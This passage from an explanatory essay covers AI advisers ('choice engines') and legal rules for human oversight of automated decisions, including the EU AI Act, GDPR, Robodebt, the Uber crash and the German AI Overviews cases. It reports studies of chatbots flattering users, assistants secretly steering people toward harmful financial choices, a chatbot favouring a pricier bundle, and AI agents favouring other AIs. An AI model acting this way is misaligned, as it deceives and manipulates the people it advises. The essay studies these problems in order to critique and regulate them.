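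Sunstein's best answer to this objection is personalisation. A choice engine can ask each person about her circumstances, which a law that applies to everyone cannot do. This works well in the refrigerator example, because the buyer can say when she plans to move, but less well for Thomas, whose answers may depend on how the software words its questions. An adviser therefore has a stronger case for correcting arithmetic than for telling people how much risk they should want to take.

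In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) sees a dilemma in using AI to help people with personal choices. Without AI, complex decisions may overwhelm people, but an AI that nudges them puts someone else in control of how they see their options. Koralus would rather have AI help people seek the truth for themselves.

### Testing a chatbot as adviser

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, asked 3,793 British and American adults questions designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a chatbot built on Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to use a chatbot, but one instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

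| Effect measured | No chatbot | Had to consult the advising chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share keeping a worse meeting room after paying a large fee | 29 points | 16 points |
| Extra share choosing the less reliable route after one bad journey | 32 points | 10 points |
| Shift in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a high random number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 |

The advising chatbot greatly reduced all three effects, but each result needs qualification. In the births question, the chatbot could supply the right answer (about 9,900), so people did not have to reason any better. In the meeting-room question, some participants had already paid £300 for a hotel room, while others had paid £30 and still owed £270. A free library room was better, but those who had paid in full had nothing more to pay for the hotel. Someone who slightly preferred the hotel could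 therefore sensibly keep it if they had paid in full but not if they still owed £270, so the 29-point gap may not all be error.

More people also dropped out of the chatbot groups. In the group without AI, 94 per cent of attentive participants finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to consult the advising chatbot and 65 per cent of those with the reflective one. The people who stayed despite the delay may have been more careful to begin with.

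The reflective chatbot did less to reduce these biases. It did not significantly reduce the meeting-room effect, and the random number influenced people almost as much as without AI. It made answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, but only among people who saw them in one order. These results are weak evidence against Koralus's approach, since a brief exchange about a hypothetical meeting room is a poor test of whether people learn to think for themselves. But neither version showed a lasting effect. When the researchers removed the AI and asked new questions about gym classes and a cinema ticket, the groups did not differ significantly.

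### Flattery

A chatbot can also lead people into errors they would not have made alone, partly because it tends to agree with them (sycophancy). The Behavioural Insights Team's *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes how an assistant could start with a user's goal of saving money and gradually give looser financial advice because the user responds better to it. The team presents this as a risk but does not measure it.

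Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the AI again. The experiments did not involve money, so they do not show that flattery leads people to choose worse pensions.

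They do expose a weakness in Sunstein's standard. If people prefer an adviser that flatters them, their satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that it helped. A pension provider would have to check whether its chatbot recommends different funds to two savers who have the same finances and goals but express different hopes about the stock market. The wording of the facts can matter too. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports that a language model evaluated the same investment data differently depending on whether the wording was positive or negative.

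### Steering for the seller's benefit

A company that earns more from one product has a reason to make its AI adviser recommend that product. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it produced ten techniques, including quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. It added warnings about ethics, which a dishonest seller could ignore.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial or emotional decisions with a neutral AI assistant or one of two that secretly tried to steer them towards harmful options. In the first version of the preprint, participants making financial decisions moved towards harmful options at rates of 62.3 and 59.6 per cent with the two manipulative assistants, compared with 35.8 per cent with the neutral one. The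 second manipulative assistant had a set of psychological tactics, but these gave it no advantage. The sample was small and the decisions were not real purchases, so the effect could be smaller in an actual shop.

A chatbot can favour the seller even if nobody tells it to. In another part of its experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team offered an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a decoy meant to make the bundle look like good value. The chatbot correctly warned that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, but then called the bundle the most logical choice. Fewer people chose the $59 subscription when they had to consult the chatbot. The decoy did not work without AI, so the chatbot appears to have created a bias it was supposed to remove.

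Shopping agents that buy on a person's behalf may have preferences of their own. The team cites research in which AI agents favoured other AI agents, and people who used AI, as trading partners over people who did not. Human participants showed no such preference. A buyer who sees only the finished purchase could not detect such a preference in an agent.

An auditor could test for commercial steering by giving the adviser the same customers twice and changing only the seller's commission. If the recommendations change, the adviser is serving the seller. This would not catch the magazine error, which had nothing to do with commission, so the auditor should also check whether adding or removing decoys changes the recommendations.

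### Defaults that become decisions

Automatic enrolment helps people like Edna because most of them leave the default alone, but a bad default can do great harm for the same reason. Suppose an employer's choice engine puts £10,000 of a worker's savings into a fund that earns 5 per cent a year before fees. After 30 years, she will have about £40,800 if the annual fee is 0.2 per cent, but only about £30,600 if it is 1.2 per cent. Being free to switch funds does little to protect her if she never checks the one she is in.

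Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein's recent work, argues that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. People have little reason to override an adviser that is usually right, so they can end up accepting its suggestions instead of deciding for themselves. Earlier experiments on uncritical acceptance make this plausible, though most used questions with right answers.

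An employer can measure how much its default health plan affects workers' choices by randomly assigning them different defaults. If 90 per cent of workers stay in a basic plan when that is the default, and 90 per cent stay in a comprehensive plan when that is the default, then the default determines the plan of at least 80 in every 100 workers. The fact that these workers keep the default is no evidence that it suits them, so the employer should ask workers to make an active choice or have a good independent reason for its default.

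### The same advice for everyone

A choice engine that uses only a few facts, such as age and income, will give many different people the same recommendation. Sunstein lists this as a risk because it would recreate the problem personalisation was meant to solve. Even detailed personalisation leaves millions of people exposed to the same underlying error. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a study in which people judged 53 per cent of a balanced set of faces to be sad rather than happy. An AI trained on their judgments classified 65 per cent as sad, and people who then received its advice eventually judged faces to be sad 61 per cent of the time. Advice from other people did not have this effect.

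Consulting several chatbots may not help, because they may share the same errors. In another study the team cites, people changed their opinions more when five AI agents expressed the same view than when one did.

Uniform advice also leaves people with less to learn from one another. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds a tension between his behavioural economics and his support for what John Stuart Mill called experiments of living. If nearly everyone chooses the same kind of pension on the engine's advice, few people will discover that another kind would have suited them better.

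### Design proposals and their evidence

The Behavioural Insights Team suggests several ways to make AI a better adviser, but has tested few of them on people making choices.

| Proposal | Evidence reported |
|---|---|
| Show advice without waiting for a request | Tested. It reduced three biases but strengthened the decoy effect, and more people dropped out |
| Ask questions that encourage reflection | Tested. It had little effect on most biases and none that lasted |
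| Point out a possible bias, for example by offering to list the risks when someone asks only for reasons to buy a share | Only partly tested, through the chatbot's general advice |
| Mention when the conversation has drifted from the user's original goal | None |
| Train models to give more weight to long-term goals than to momentary approval | None for this use |
| Tell the chatbot to act as a sceptical reviewer | Related prompts improved models' own reasoning, but the team reports no test of whether people chose better |
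| Train models on records of human choices | One model became better at predicting behaviour, which is not the same as giving good advice |

The last proposal could help people or harm them. Researchers trained that model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, and it could predict their behaviour even in new situations. An adviser using such predictions might recognise that a saver is about to panic and sell, and remind her of her plan. A seller could use them to offer her a high fee when she is most likely to accept it.

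## Writing rules for oversight and responsibility

A person claiming benefits can't opt out of the software that the benefits agency uses. Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect people in this position by requiring a human to oversee the software or make the final decision. How much this helps depends on what the rule requires the human to do and whether people can do it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

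The European Union's AI Act applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The company that supplies the system (the provider) can build the measures in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to carry out.

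Paragraph 4 lists the tasks that the system must enable its overseers to perform, "as appropriate and proportionate". The experiments described earlier suggest that each of these tasks is harder than it sounds.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | When an AI that classified heart sounds got steadily worse, only 37.5 per cent of physicians said so even when asked |
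| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm that biased models did to clinicians' accuracy |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override it | Only about a tenth of judges outperformed a bail algorithm |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop the system | An officer with 400 agent requests a day has about a minute to spot a problem in each |

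Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. Clause 4(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that overseers resist it. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. This is unlikely to achieve much, since even 20 hours of AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

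Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a benefits agency sets its officers' targets and decides how many files they receive. The supplier may know nothing about either, yet it has the duty to keep officers aware that they might over-rely on its product. Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss how hard it would be to enforce such a duty in court.

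Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches and their errors are unrelated, only 16 per cent get past both. But two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake. Separate confirmation is important because the two-person crews in the flight simulator made as many errors as people working alone.

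### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines that term. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A benefits agency should keep them longer, since a tribunal may take more than six months to rule.

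Article 26 sets no limit on workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The word "support" could include enough time to read a file, so a regulator could argue that 63 seconds per decision is too little, but would have no figure to enforce.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them six days before that, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, so the 2027 date applies to a benefits agency. Some older systems also have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas'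 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Data protection law and two American rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an agency should check the current text.

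Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "accept" on every file. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, a "suspend" recommendation that officers almost always accept might itself count as the decision, though the Schufa case concerned private lending.

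Officers may accept nearly every recommendation because the model is nearly always right. Under the Schufa test, an agency worried about Article 22 then has an incentive to welcome a few pointless rejections as proof that people are involved. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead uses the standard of "meaningful human involvement", which leaves much for the regulator and the courts to decide.

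California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible, but the analysis is hard to verify because a log can show only that someone opened a file.

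California's rules apply to businesses. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building frameworks for government that include human review. Montana's 2025 law requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations, and lets that person reject or change them.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two basic faults. First, they assume that people can do the oversight required, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Second, they legitimise flawed systems, because a promise of human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend.

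The evidence on Green's first point is mixed. People miss many of an AI's errors and often override it when it is right, but the workers who screened child-abuse calls reduced the effect of faulty risk scores by checking records that many reviewers cannot see. Green's claim that policies assume people can oversee an algorithm, without requiring anyone to check that they can, is better supported.

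His second point is harder to measure, but an example shows the danger. Suppose a model would wrongly suspend 5 per cent of valid claims. The agency's managers would never let it act alone, but they buy it because officers will review its recommendations. If officers catch a fifth of the errors, the agency still wrongly suspends 4 per cent of valid claims. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

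One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may need someone who can hear her explanation and change the outcome. Another argument, from dignity, is that the state should not take away someone's rent money unless a person has considered her case. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, which is impossible for software. Requiring a named official to sign a decision also gives the public someone to question.

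These are good reasons to involve a person, but they support a different job from the one most officers have. An officer who approves forty recommendations a day without speaking to anyone does little for a claimant's dignity, however accurate she is. A claimant who wants to contest a suspension needs an officer with time to listen, mainly after the software has made its recommendation. An agency could therefore provide a good hearing for those who ask for one, even if routinely checking every file achieves little.

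The other reply, which Green himself proposes, is to keep human review but require proof that it works. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it before the agency adopted the system. Spatola would add tests of whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system, and monitoring for over-reliance once it is in use. Testing reviewers answers Green's first objection better than his second, because it cannot show whether the agency should automate the decision at all.

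### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little a reviewer can do when the rule itself is wrong. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain, sometimes about a job from years before. If the person did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

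Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earned nothing, correctly reported no income, and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system uses that average to calculate that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

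Australian law based the benefit on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

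The system did what its designers intended, so the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and it could occur without any front-line officer misreading a file. The Commission's report describes several latent conditions that let the error through.

| Latent condition | How it let the error through |
|---|---|
| Officials set legal advice aside | Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to ministers did not disclose the problem |
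| The budget relied on the savings | Officials had a reason not to reopen the legal question |
| Recipients had to disprove the debt | A missing payslip could turn into a debt |
| The scheme cut out human checks | Staff no longer routinely obtained payroll records from employers, and early letters omitted the helpline number |
| Outside review was weak | Tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging, but the agency did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished. Departments also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government |

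Some staff noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to senior managers in 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. She had no power to change the rule, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

In Robodebt, having an officer approve each debt would have helped only if she had the payslips and could refuse to apply the average. Article 14 of the AI Act might not cover a European version of Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A regulator who inspects only systems labelled "AI" could miss a harmful formula in a spreadsheet. Before approving any system of this kind, regulators should ask to see the legal advice on the rule it applies.

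### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it may take the blame for decisions made elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times quotes her comparison with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike that part, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system at its operator's expense.

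On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. While the test software was driving, Uber disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez received an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

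The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of testing too.

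The legal consequences were much more one-sided. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez might have prevented the death had she been watching, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her inattention was foreseeable. The Straits Times reports an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. If a company knows many operators will fail to intervene, it can't treat each failure as a surprise. The same goes for an agency that sets a target of forty files a day and then disciplines an officer for accepting a wrong recommendation without reading the bank statements. A fair rule would give the duty to prevent an error to whoever could have prevented it, including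 the manager who set the target.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Blame could still be useful if it made people more careful. The best evidence for this is the accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors, but those who had to answer for their response speed or their performance on a separate tracking task did not.

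In an earlier study by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots know that their lives and licences depend on their decisions, so a reminder from a researcher may add little. Benefits officers are probably more like the pilots than the students, since they already answer to managers and tribunals.

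Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research helps to explain when accountability works. People think more carefully if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. If they learn this only afterwards, they tend to defend what they did. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it.

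Prosecuting or dismissing someone after a disaster meets few of these conditions. An agency would do better to tell officers in advance that an experienced colleague will discuss five randomly chosen files with them each month, including some in which the recommendation was right. The colleague should ask what they checked and why. If officers discover that this colleague always agrees with the model's recommendation, they may learn only how to justify accepting it.

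### Warnings and liability

Chatbots often come with a warning that they can make mistakes and that the user should check the answer. Such warnings can also shift responsibility from the supplier to the user. In 2026, a German court considered a version of the argument that they do, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results.

When users searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI Overview answered that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It had confused the company with others, and none of the linked pages supported the connection. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction that barred Google from repeating most of the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

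Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for making it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which the publisher is liable even if the full article corrects it. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

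The court remarked that the answer carried no sign of being unreliable. A prominent warning might have helped Google, but probably not much, because the court's other reasons would still apply. A warning may protect readers who heed it, but the publishers were not the readers, and it would do nothing for them if their customers ignored it. A benefits claimant is in the same position, because the officer sees the words "check this recommendation" but the claimant loses the money if the officer ignores them.

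German law is unsettled. A Berlin court ruled on 1 June that AI Overviews were just a new format for search results, but The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that this was a trademark case and that the summary had apparently been fairly accurate. In September a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling after Google's AI attached another man's criminal proceedings to a local doctor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google announced an appeal in the Munich case but then settled, so no higher court has decided the question. None of these cases establishes who is liable when an officer follows wrong advice from her own agency's software.

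A general warning has two weaknesses as a way of preventing errors. It appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it does not help the reader decide which to doubt, unlike the ratings in the physicians' nudge trial. The reader may also be unable to check the answer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis in which the overviews were right 91 per cent of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56 per cent of the right answers. A reader who followed the links would often have been unable to tell whether the answer was right.

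A regulator could refuse to accept a warning as a safeguard unless the supplier has shown that people who see it catch more errors and that these people have the time and evidence to check.

### Presence or performance

Most current rules require a person to be present in the process. A typical clause for a benefits agency might read:

> An officer with suitable training and authority must review every recommendation to suspend a payment before the agency acts on it.

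This is cheap to inspect, because an auditor only has to look for the officer's name and training record. It also ensures that someone could stop an obvious error. A rule based on measured performance would look more like this:

> The agency may act on the system's recommendations to suspend payments only while tests under normal working conditions show that (a) its staff wrongly suspend fewer valid claims with the system than without it, and miss no more overpayments; and (b) they accept fewer than 25 per cent of its wrong recommendations, after allowing for the margin of error. The agency must repeat the tests every six months and after any significant change. If it fails a test, it must stop using the recommendations until it passes another.

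An office can satisfy one clause and break the other. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations to suspend, of which 500 are wrong. In the first office, officers open every file but let 450 of the errors through. In the second, officers read only the 2,000 riskiest files, but read them carefully, and let 100 errors through. The first office complies with the presence rule and the second breaks it, although the second wrongly suspends 350 fewer people. Under part (b) of the performance rule, the first office fails because it misses 90 per cent of the errors, and the second passes because it misses only 20 per cent.

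But the second office also suspends thousands of payments without anyone reading the files, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not allow. Some claimants will have an explanation that no model could have taken into account. A performance rule therefore works best when claimants also have a right to reach an officer who can reverse the suspension, preferably before the money stops.

Performance rules are also expensive and can be manipulated. An agency that chooses its own test files can pick errors that are easy to spot, so an outside body should choose the files. A small council may not have the 31 officers per group that the earlier trial design required, but several councils using the same software could test it together if their working conditions were similar. When a dispute is about values, such as how much leniency young claimants deserve, there may be no right answer to test against.

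Neither clause would necessarily have stopped Robodebt. If the testers had treated the averaged income as correct, the scheme could have passed with a high score. The rule should therefore require that the test's correct answers follow the law and relevant tribunal decisions, and that the agency publish the legal advice behind them.
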